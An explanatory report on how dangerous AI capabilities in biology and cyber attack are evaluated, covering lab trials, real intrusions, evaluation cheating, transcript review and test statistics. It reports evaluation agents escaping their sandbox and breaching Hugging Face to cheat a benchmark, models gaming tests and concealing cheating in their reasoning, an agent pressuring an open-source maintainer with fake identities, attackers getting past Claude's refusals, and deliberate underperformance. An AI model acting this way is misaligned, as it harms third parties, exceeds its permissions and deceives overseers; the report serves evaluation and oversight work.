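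The computer and laboratory results differed most for DNA assembly. On ABC-Bench's Fragment Design, novices scored 78% with AI and 17% without it. In the laboratory trial, people had to choose and assemble DNA pieces themselves, and AI gave them no clear advantage. The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first order for materials sooner than the others, but were about as likely to order the right ones. The two studies may have used models of different strength, and the tasks weren't identical, so the gap doesn't reflect only the difference between computer and laboratory work. Fragment Design gives the model a clear specification and lets it test its own code, whereas people in the laboratory first had to work out what to ask.

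This suggests that part of the problem is separate from manual skill. Experts write most benchmark questions, using the right terms and including the relevant facts. A beginner may leave out an important detail or fail to notice that an answer is wrong. *LABBench2* (2026), a newer version of the laboratory question set LAB-Bench, shows a similar effect without human participants. Its questions have open answers and often require the model to find information or work with files. Models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on it than on the original.

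Hands-on skill also matters, and some of it is hard to put into words, such as keeping samples clean or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture to a model. Using the models more didn't predict success at growing cells. People's belief that AI was helping them fell between the second week and the eighth, while the belief that it would have helped rose among people without AI.

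In this trial, the models were most useful when a clear list of steps was enough, and least useful when they had to get technical details right themselves. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI seemed to help most with this task. Assembling DNA, which depends more on choosing the right sequences, went worse. These results make it too simple to say that AI can plan but can't help with hands-on work. Better models could get the technical details right without any change in how people learn manual skills.

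### Robots as a bridge

A laboratory robot could narrow the gap because it replaces some of the hand skills that a novice lacks. If a model can write the robot's program, the robot can carry out the model's plan without relying on the novice's technique.

Liu and colleagues gave o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, the instructions for a commercial DNA assembly kit and webcam photographs of a robot's work surface. A person told the model where the materials were and how concentrated the DNA was. The model calculated the amounts and wrote the robot's program. When the program would not start, the person copied the error message back to the model, which consistently fixed the fault in one attempt. The robot then ran the program without further changes. The team did this three times, and sequencing confirmed that the DNA was assembled correctly each time.

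The model did better here than in the simulated version of the task. The team thinks this is because the person kept trying the program until the error messages stopped, whereas in the simulation the model sometimes submitted its work without checking it properly. So a computer-based test can underestimate what a model would achieve with a little ordinary help. The trial with novices had shown a gap in the opposite direction.

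Three successes are weak evidence that the method is reliable, because a method that worked only half the time would succeed three times in a row in one case out of eight. The experiment also used a standard kit, with a test piece of DNA that the manufacturer supplies to show that the kit works. People set up the materials and handled the tests afterwards. The model controlled one step in an automated laboratory, but it didn't choose the experiment, interpret the results or decide what to do next.

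In later work, a model did more of the design and people did the laboratory work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports tests, conducted with its partner Onava, of proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs. The proteins showed signs of attaching to all five intended targets. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the result can't be credited to GPT-6.2 alone. It shows that a general model's designs can hold up in laboratory tests when professionals carry out the work, but it provides no evidence about what a beginner could do with the same designs.

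Robots also leave much of the work to people, who have to buy and set up the machine, load it with the right materials and notice when a result looks wrong. A robot will carry out a bad plan just as it would a good one, and models often gave the novices in Active Site's trial bad technical details. Automation would therefore help most if the models' designs had also become reliable, which the newer results on computer-based tasks suggest but do not prove.

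A new trial could test this by giving robots to both groups of novices and AI to only one. If the AI group then completed many more projects, a lack of hand skills would have been an important part of what held AI users back in 2025. If both groups improved equally, the improvement would be due to the robots, and a high score for writing robot programs would be less reason for concern about the model.

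## Evidence from real systems outside the test

The trial with novices checked computer-based biology tests against physical work. Tests of cyber attack can be checked in a similar way against what models have done on real systems. Spies and criminals have used models to break into organisations, models under evaluation have broken out of a test, and some organisations have let models attack their own systems.

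These cases involve real targets and sometimes real victims, but in most of them nobody was trying to measure anything. On a cyber range, the evaluator knows how many attempts the model made, where each one started and what people contributed. Outside a test, at least one of these facts is usually unknown.

### A state-linked spying campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

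Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including mapping networks, exploiting flaws and sorting the stolen data. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic also estimates that people intervened at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

People contributed more than those few minutes suggest. They chose the targets and built the software that split each attack into small tasks for Claude. They got past its refusals by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. They also decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, and what data to take.

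They had to check Claude's results too, because it overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that didn't work. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A false claim earns no credit on a range, but in a real operation it wastes time, and someone has to be skilled enough to notice it.

The 80% to 90% figure is Claude's share of the work. The rest included decisions that everything else depended on, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude could have got that far by itself. Step counts on AISI's ranges have a similar weakness, because some steps take far longer than others. Anthropic and outside security experts told CyberScoop that effective AI-driven attacks still required skilled people (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*).

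All the figures come from Anthropic. The company could see what the group did with Claude but not with other tools, so it may have missed some of the human work. Its report names no victims, which makes the intrusions hard for outsiders to check.

The campaign took place about seven months before AISI first reported that a model had finished The Last Ones. A model evidently doesn't have to complete a range unaided to be useful to skilled attackers.

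Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that criminals, activists and lone individuals have since adopted the same way of working. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken.

AI was not always the reason an attack succeeded. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker whose AI agent found targets and started attacks by itself. But the confirmed impact came from flaws that the attacker exploited by hand.

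### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack run from start to finish by AI agents. The company did not yet know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own.

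OpenAI had been using ExploitGym, the large benchmark of known flaws, to test GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and had given them no direct access to the internet. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in internal software. They then found Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed online, and used them with further flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems.

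Nobody had asked the OpenAI agents to attack Hugging Face. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation.

OpenAI gave the sequence of events in a technical report in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual network activity, which staff trace to an ExploitGym run. They let the run continue. |
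| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over an internal server and shuts it down. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents start to reach the internet through a different flaw. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own models. |

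The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running a command on one of Hugging Face's production systems to having administrative access to several groups of linked machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

Nobody helped the agents with the attack, but OpenAI had created unusually favourable conditions for it. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those joined the attack. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood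 Research, another AI safety organisation.

The internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Sol failed every run on Zero Energy and that OpenAI had rated it "High" for cyber capability but not "Critical". The incident is weak evidence that these tests missed an ability to take over a company's systems, because the other model led the attack and Sol's agents could use what it had found. One Sol agent repeated a working attack on another of Hugging Face's systems but failed to get wider access from there.

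This is the best confirmed of the main cases. Hugging Face detected and analysed the attack before it knew the source. After its own investigation, it replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI later found among the agents' files. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its main findings.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts without payment, but their work had limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the agreed period began on 26 June, but almost all their data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and their remit did not include the extent of the security damage. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models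 involved, to read the transcripts, and they warn that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

OpenAI believes the incident implies that the abilities AISI measured on its ranges also apply to real systems. That seems generally right, because the agents got into Hugging Face from outside, moved through its network and took data, even though the company had a working security team. Hugging Face detected and stopped them only after they had taken credentials and code. The intrusion took place over a weekend, so a slow response may have helped the agents. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

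The incident is a poor guide to what one agent can do, though. AISI's published range scores come from separate runs, while hundreds of agents at Hugging Face shared their discoveries. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time. A range that tests one agent at a time could therefore underestimate what an attacker with many agents could do.

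### AISI's search of its own cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* covers attacks on cloud systems, which Zero Energy did not test. In a two-week exercise, staff used several leading models to attack a separate copy of the institute's own cloud-based research platform. The copy held no real data but had the same defences as the live version.

The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and had to reach other people's data or steal credentials. AISI tried three methods. In one, a model read the platform's source code and listed possible flaws. In another, an autonomous agent explored the running system. In the third, a security researcher worked with a model and approved each action before it ran.

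Both the autonomous agent and the researcher working with a model found a serious mistake in how the platform was isolated. An ordinary user could exploit it in five steps to reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for under £150 in tokens.

That price excludes the work of the people who built the agent's tools and gave it a starting point inside the platform, and of the engineers who checked its findings. AISI ran the whole exercise but doesn't specify whether the £150 attempt was autonomous or guided, so the human contribution is uncertain. Reading the source code took the least effort to set up but the most staff time overall, because experienced engineers had to separate the real problems from many exaggerated ones.

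AISI also doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the £150 may understate the cost per success. But the whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, so the cost per success would be under £1,000 even if all the other spending had gone on failed attempts to find this attack.

This account comes from AISI itself, though it has little reason to invent a flaw in its own security. AISI says the attack used skills similar to those its ranges test. The exercise also gives some evidence about detection, which Zero Energy did not measure. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced one noticed some of its more aggressive behaviour. Whether a model is caught may therefore depend heavily on the defender's monitoring. AISI did not test whether a security team would have reacted to those alerts in time.

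The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a larger exercise in which teams from nine UK government organisations used models to search public government code for flaws for a month, without attacking a running system. They recorded 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. The teams already knew about some of these problems and had dealt with them, and people had to check the results. The centre cautions that a model with a high benchmark score won't necessarily find and fix real flaws.

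RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites a Stanford study in which an AI system outperformed most human professionals in certain kinds of authorised attack on a live network.

### The missing denominator

Reports of real attacks are mostly reports of successes. To turn them into a success rate, someone would also have to count the failures. The number of intrusions that the public hears about is roughly

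$$\text{reported intrusions} = N \times p \times d$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $d$ is the chance that someone detects a successful intrusion and makes it public. Models with very different success rates could produce the same number of reported intrusions. Five reports could come from 10 attempts with a 50% success rate if every success is reported, or from 10,000 attempts with a 0.1% success rate if half of the successes are reported.

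The campaign Anthropic reported is unusual because the number of attempts is partly known. If the "handful" of successful intrusions means four, the group got into about 13% of its 30 targets. CyberScoop's article described at least 30 breaches, which would make the success rate 100%. The 13% figure reflects Claude and its operators together, and it counts only intrusions that Anthropic could confirm.

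The numbers from Hugging Face also don't give a success rate. Dividing the 700 attacking agents by the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched gives the share that joined the attack. The agents also helped one another, so they amount to one successful attack rather than 700 independent ones. OpenAI mentions unsuccessful attempts but doesn't say how many there were.

Selective disclosure makes the problem worse. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. An earlier Anthropic study covered 832 banned accounts, and GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* says it included only those with enough detail to assess. Anthropic drew 13,873 observations of malicious activity from that study, but a large number of observations can't correct for how the accounts were chosen.

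Companies have little reason to publicise dull failures, so public reports make models look more capable than they are. Reports can also make models look less capable, because some successful intrusions go unnoticed and a developer can't see what attackers do with a model that runs on the attackers' own computers.

It is also hard to know how much the model contributed. Suppose that a skilled state group would get into a certain company 90% of the time without AI and 95% of the time with a capable model. The likelihood ratio for a success is then 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the break-in is almost no evidence about the model. Anthropic's records of who did what are much better evidence. At Hugging Face, no person was trying to break in, so the success is strong evidence about the models. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends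 asking what a model adds to the tools that a particular actor already has.

Real attackers also choose their targets, while every model on a range faces the same network. The agents that reached Hugging Face used login details that happened to be exposed. Their success doesn't show that they could have broken into any company someone else chose, and success rates from The Last Ones can't be adjusted to predict how often they would.

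The real cases and the ranges show the same general trend toward attacks with less human help. In September 2025, attackers used a model for most of the work but made the main decisions themselves. AISI reported the first complete unaided attack on a range in April 2026, and an unaided attack on a real company followed in July. The evidence for unaided attacks on real companies is that one incident, led by a model that was never released.

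The missing numbers are easiest to collect in authorised tests, because the system's owner controls the number of attempts. AISI plans to repeat its exercise as models improve. If it also published the failed attempts, and which successful ones its monitoring had flagged, the results would give a success rate for a real system with real defences.

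## When a recorded pass or failure is wrong

A success rate is unreliable if some of the passes and failures behind it are wrong. A model can pass a long task without using the ability the task was designed to test, for example by finding the answer in the evaluator's software. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to that ability, such as a broken tool or a token budget that is too small. Both errors are easy to miss on long tasks, because a model may take hundreds of actions while the score records only whether it reached the goal.

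### Prohibited shortcuts

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) examined cyber tests in which a model has to find a hidden flag. AISI defines cheating as taking an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules to try to reach the goal in a way the task wasn't meant to allow. The definition doesn't depend on whether the model intended to deceive anyone.

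All five models in the analysis tried to cheat without being prompted to. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. More capable models didn't clearly cheat more often, and AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its models.

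These rates count attempts to cheat, not false passes. AISI says it reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and that, to its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated the results. The true rate of attempts is probably somewhat higher, because the automated monitor AISI used may have missed some.

The models commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. Suppose a task is meant to test whether a model can work out how a compiled program functions. If the model finds a published solution, it has only shown that it can search. If it breaks into the server that marks the answers, it has shown hacking skill, possibly more than the task required, but not that it can analyse the program. Evaluators should therefore deny credit for the task and report the shortcut as a separate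 finding.

AISI once misconfigured a task so that it was impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. The separate finding matters here because the attempt was informative even though the failure on the task was meaningless. The attack on Hugging Face by agents trying to cheat on a benchmark was also informative.

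A pass can also mislead when the model breaks no rule, as with contamination or the router error on Zero Energy.

An evaluator who catches a model cheating still doesn't know whether the model would have passed without cheating. METR (2026) had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating on software tasks at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same agent tools. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert when the model succeeds at it half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated.

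| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting runs where the model cheated as failures may be too harsh, since the model might have been able to solve the task properly. Discarding those runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

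### AISI's July incident

A few days after AISI published its analysis, agents in one of its own tests went much further. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. In 10 of them, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, on the live internet and against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

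AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 acted out of scope in about 21% of its 43 runs, and Sol in about 3% of its 35. But the Mythos 5 runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and login details that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity. Sharing between runs is a problem for scoring as well as for safety, because a later run could have succeeded partly through an earlier run's work.

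The task was partly to blame, because in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the range without breaking the rules. But some agents also broke the rules when they had correct instructions. Anthropic later replayed the task from a point shortly before the known misbehaviour, and Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Because of that starting point, the 83% isn't an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this in general, but the comparison does suggest that the model mattered as well as the faulty set-up.

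A score that only records whether an agent reached the goal would not have shown any of this. AISI found out because its security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. The range was built to measure network attacks, but the transcripts also contained evidence about social engineering.

### What transcript review takes

A transcript is the full log of a run. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists its contents as the task instructions, the model's commentary and reasoning, and its tool calls and their results. To check a pass, a reviewer finds the actions that produced the answer and judges whether the model used the ability the task was meant to test.

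Reviewers have to judge by what the model did, because asking the model is quicker but unreliable. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also a poor guide. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. In AISI's follow-up to the July incident, Mythos 5 would agree that attacking a target was harmful and then attack it anyway, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

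Reviewing transcripts takes a lot of expert time, because the reviewer has to know the task well enough to recognise a solution its designers didn't intend. After the incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 older transcripts containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Reading them at ten minutes each would take one person about 6,700 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work.

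Evaluators therefore use models to do most of the reading. When Anthropic searched for incidents in its own cyber evaluations, it first scanned for signs of internet access and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. AISI revised its cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used examples that people had found to estimate how many cases it missed. Experts therefore still have to find examples and check what the monitor flags. Even with automated scanning, AISI needed "hours and days" to review the 122 runs from July. Such delays matter when an evaluator has only two or three weeks with a model before release.

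Transcript review can make a pass much stronger evidence of capability. In the earlier worked example, 60% of capable models and 3% of incapable ones passed the hard task, so a pass raised the evaluator's confidence from 20% to 83%. If 10% of the models that would otherwise fail pass by cheating, the pass rates become 64% and 12.7%, and a pass raises confidence to only 56%. If transcript review catches nine out of ten of these false passes, a pass raises confidence to about 79%. Since a hard task produces few passes and each one affects the conclusion a lot, it makes sense for experts to read all of them and to rely more on automated scanning for the failures.

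NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, wants evaluators to develop shared methods for finding and preventing cheating. It also expects AI-based transcript review to become more useful as evaluators try to learn how models solved tasks as well as whether they did.

### Failures caused by the test

Transcripts can also show that a failure had little to do with the model's ability. AISI warns that bugs sometimes stop an agent from solving a task. Weak elicitation can also cause failures, though the effect may be small. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI thought it might have slightly underestimated open-weight models because it hadn't tuned its tests for them.

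Small token budgets are a more serious problem. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that this estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a small fraction of what models need to finish The Last Ones. The tasks behind the estimate are shorter than The Last Ones, so the limit may have been enough for many of them, but some failures could have happened only because the model ran out of tokens. AISI later found that raising such limits changes how fast the leading models appear to improve.

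A model may also get stuck before it reaches the part of the task that evaluators care about. On AISI's ranges, this made Mythos Preview's first failure on the industrial network hard to interpret. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding where a model fails and then testing why.

### Reaching a stage and failing at it

Shao and colleagues built four kinds of security task with checkpoints along the way. A model gets credit for a checkpoint only if the evidence appears in its transcript, for example in the output of a command, and not merely for trying the right action. For each task, the researchers identified the first point at which the model could use the ability they wanted to measure. They call reaching that point exposure. The chance of completing the task is then

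$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{exposure}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{exposure})$$

A low success rate can come from either factor, but only the second concerns the ability being tested.

The paper's main task tests whether a model can find a piece of information, carry out a series of other actions, and then use the information correctly. In a first set of 15 runs per model, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded every time and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, succeeded only five times. Flash never found the information in nine of its ten failures, so those nine don't show that it is bad at remembering or reusing information. In the six runs where it did find the information, it succeeded five times.

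The transcripts suggested that Flash often wasted effort trying to log in to one service when it should have been exploring others. To test this, the researchers ran Flash three times on each of 92 newly generated versions of the task. It received a hint in one run, a placebo in another, and no message in the third. The hint explained only what type of service Flash was dealing with, and the placebo was a message of the same length with no useful content. The placebo matters because any interruption might change what a model does next.

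Equipment faults spoiled a few runs, which the researchers recorded separately from the model's own failures and excluded. That left 87 pairs to compare. Flash found the information in 95.4% of runs with the real hint and 65.5% with the placebo. In 32 pairs, Flash found it in only one of the two runs, and in 29 of those pairs it was the run with the real hint. A split this uneven would be very unlikely by chance ($p \approx 0.000003$).

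Checkpoint analysis can give a misleadingly high success rate for a late stage, because the runs that reach it unaided may be the ones that happened to go well. The hint also helps with this problem. With it, 88 runs reached the stage, many more than without it, and 86 of them finished, so Flash could evidently reuse the information once it had found it.

The researchers then repeated the experiment, with the same hint and limits, on the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash.

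| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the information, placebo | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Found the information, real hint | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Completed the task, placebo | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Completed the task, real hint | 94.3% | 30.8% |
| Completed the task after finding the information, all runs | 97.6% | 36.1% |

The hint made the newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, less likely to find the information, though its effect on the model's final success rate wasn't statistically significant. With the placebo, the model nearly always found the information but usually failed later. The two models had trouble with different parts of the task, so someone who looked only at completed tasks might wrongly conclude that the newer model was a weaker version of the older one.

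Shao and colleagues don't know why Gemini 3.7 Flash failed in the later stages. The limits may have suited it badly, since the researchers capped each response at 1,024 tokens and kept the settings from the earlier experiment. Keeping those settings was right for a fair comparison, but it means that even a failure after exposure could be partly a failure of elicitation.

Another task was meant to test how models respond when an action keeps giving an ambiguous result, but none of the 20 relevant runs reached the second ambiguous result. Both models had high overall success rates, but the researchers couldn't use the runs to make the comparison they wanted.

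The tasks were small and run in controlled environments, and only two Gemini models received hints in the main experiments. The method should still be useful for dangerous-capability tests. If a model gets stuck early on a range, an evaluator can help it past that point and see how far it gets. Success after a hint wouldn't count as an unaided pass, but it would show that the first failure wasn't evidence that the model is weak at the later stages.

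### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also fail on purpose, for example to avoid restrictions that would follow from a high score. Zvi Mowshowitz suspected something similar when GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology questions.

Deliberate failure weakens failures as evidence far more than it weakens passes, because a model can't use an ability it lacks. Suppose that one in ten capable models that could pass a test fails it on purpose. On the easy test from the earlier example, which 99% of capable models and 80% of incapable ones would otherwise pass, a failure would lower the evaluator's confidence from 20% only to 12% instead of 1%. On the hard task, a pass would still raise it to 82%, instead of the 83% it would reach without deliberate failures.

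### Why behaviour gives only a lower bound

Barnett and Thiergart's point that evaluations can only set a lower bound on ability holds even when the model is trying, and it can be written as an inequality. Let $p(e)$ be its chance of completing a task with a particular set-up $e$, meaning the prompts, tools and budget. If $E$ is every possible set-up and $E'$ is the smaller collection that evaluators have tried, then

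$$\max_{e \in E'} p(e) \le \max_{e \in E} p(e)$$

The best result so far may be far below the best possible result, but one genuine success proves that a model can do the task in at least one way.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, extends the argument to models that hide what they can do. Mahran starts from the idea that a model can respond differently to two inputs only if it can tell them apart. Let $B$ be a strong model that can distinguish every pair of inputs that a weaker model $C$ can. It is then possible for $B$ to give exactly the response that $C$ would give to every input $s$:

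$$\beta_B(s) = \beta_C(s) \quad \text{for all } s$$

Here $\beta$ stands for a model's response. An evaluator who sees only responses cannot tell the two models apart with any test. Harder questions don't help, because $B$ can also answer those as $C$ would.

The weaker model can't imitate the stronger one in the same way. If $C$ can't distinguish two inputs, it has to respond identically to both. When no single response is right for both, $C$ must get at least one wrong, so a test that includes both inputs will expose the weakness.

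Mahran proves that a perfect imitation could exist but doesn't show that a real model could work one out. A model that imitates imperfectly may leave traces, but these would show only that it differs from the weaker model, not that it is hiding something. The proof also concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which a model needs to complete a task but which isn't enough on its own. For example, a program that only copies its input can tell all inputs apart but can't do anything else.

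A developer who argues from test results alone that a model lacks a dangerous ability is assuming that the model tried to succeed. That assumption may be reasonable for many current models, but it needs its own evidence, which could come from the model's internal workings or its training. A model can also reach the right answer through a shortcut, so a pass establishes a lower bound on the intended ability only if the evaluator has checked how the model got there.

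### What a report should disclose

A reader who sees only "the model passed" can't make that check. To make a pass credible, an evaluator should disclose

- what the rules were, what the model was told about them, and whether it had internet access or active safeguards;
- whether anyone had confirmed that the task was solvable by the intended route, or whether no such route was known;
- how many runs the evaluator started, and how many it excluded and why;
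- any hints or other human help, and whether separate runs could share information;
- who or what reviewed the transcripts, how many of the passes they covered, and how often any automated monitor misses known cases of cheating;
- how the evaluator scored shortcuts, and what the result would have been under other reasonable rules.

The last item can matter more than the headline score. For example, METR published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. If it had published only the first, 11.3 hours, readers would have had no reason to doubt it.

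Readers also need to know who controlled publication. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to review and approve its post, and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Developers that test their own models have even more control over what they publish. They could make their claims easier to check by letting an outside expert read the transcripts of the passes, including any they can't safely publish.

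## Cost and statistical power

Careful checking makes a pass more trustworthy but doesn't increase the number of passes. AISI's published range results are based on about ten runs per model, and more runs would be fairly cheap. The larger problem is that evaluators have few such tests, because they take months to build.

### Building a test and running it

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Irregular spent six months on FrontierCyber, whose challenges need racks of real devices, a way to reset each device to the same state between runs, and controlled network connections. For AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues relied on six senior security experts, each with more than five years of experience.

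The runs themselves are cheap by comparison.

| Test and model | Cost of one run | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | $429 (median) | Help Net Security |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 (median) | Help Net Security |
| The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 | AISI |
| The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 | about $46 | AISI |
| The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro | about $1.19 | AISI |

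The figures for Zero Energy come from Help Net Security. Engadget reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50. The figures for The Last Ones are AISI's estimates for a full 100 million tokens at the developers' advertised prices. If the average Zero Energy run cost about as much as the median one, the two Astra models' 23 completed runs cost roughly $6,700 in total. One security engineer's pay for five months would be several times that.

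Running costs will rise as tasks get longer. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. At the Opus price, a billion tokens would cost about $850, so a single run of a week-long task could cost thousands of dollars. Failed runs also tend to be more expensive, because a model that succeeds can stop early, while one that is stuck may use its whole budget.

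The building cost matters more if a test is useful only briefly. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Axios, warned that evaluations meant to challenge models for years now saturate within months. Zero Energy can no longer show whether a new model is better than GPT-6.2 Astra at this kind of attack, except perhaps by the model's speed. It is still useful for testing weaker models, and AISI plans to try it on other companies' systems.

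Long tasks also take up experts' time. On FrontierCyber, experts have to work out which flaws a model used and how much credit to give a partial attempt. Irregular uses an AI grader to help and calibrates it against experts' marks.

In biology, people carry out the tasks. Active Site's trial offered 153 participants 39 four-hour sessions each, or nearly 24,000 hours of laboratory time if everyone had attended every session. Righetti's earlier proposal would have given each participant a budget of $50,000. Giving 153 people that much would cost about $7.7 million before any other expenses, so repeating such a trial for each new model is hardly realistic.

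### What ten runs can show

A model that finishes 3 of 10 runs may have a true success rate above or below 30%. An exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that count. It assumes that every run has the same chance of success and that runs don't affect one another.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones, 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
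| Kimi K3, The Last Ones, 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint, The Last Ones, 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint, The Last Ones, 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy, 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |

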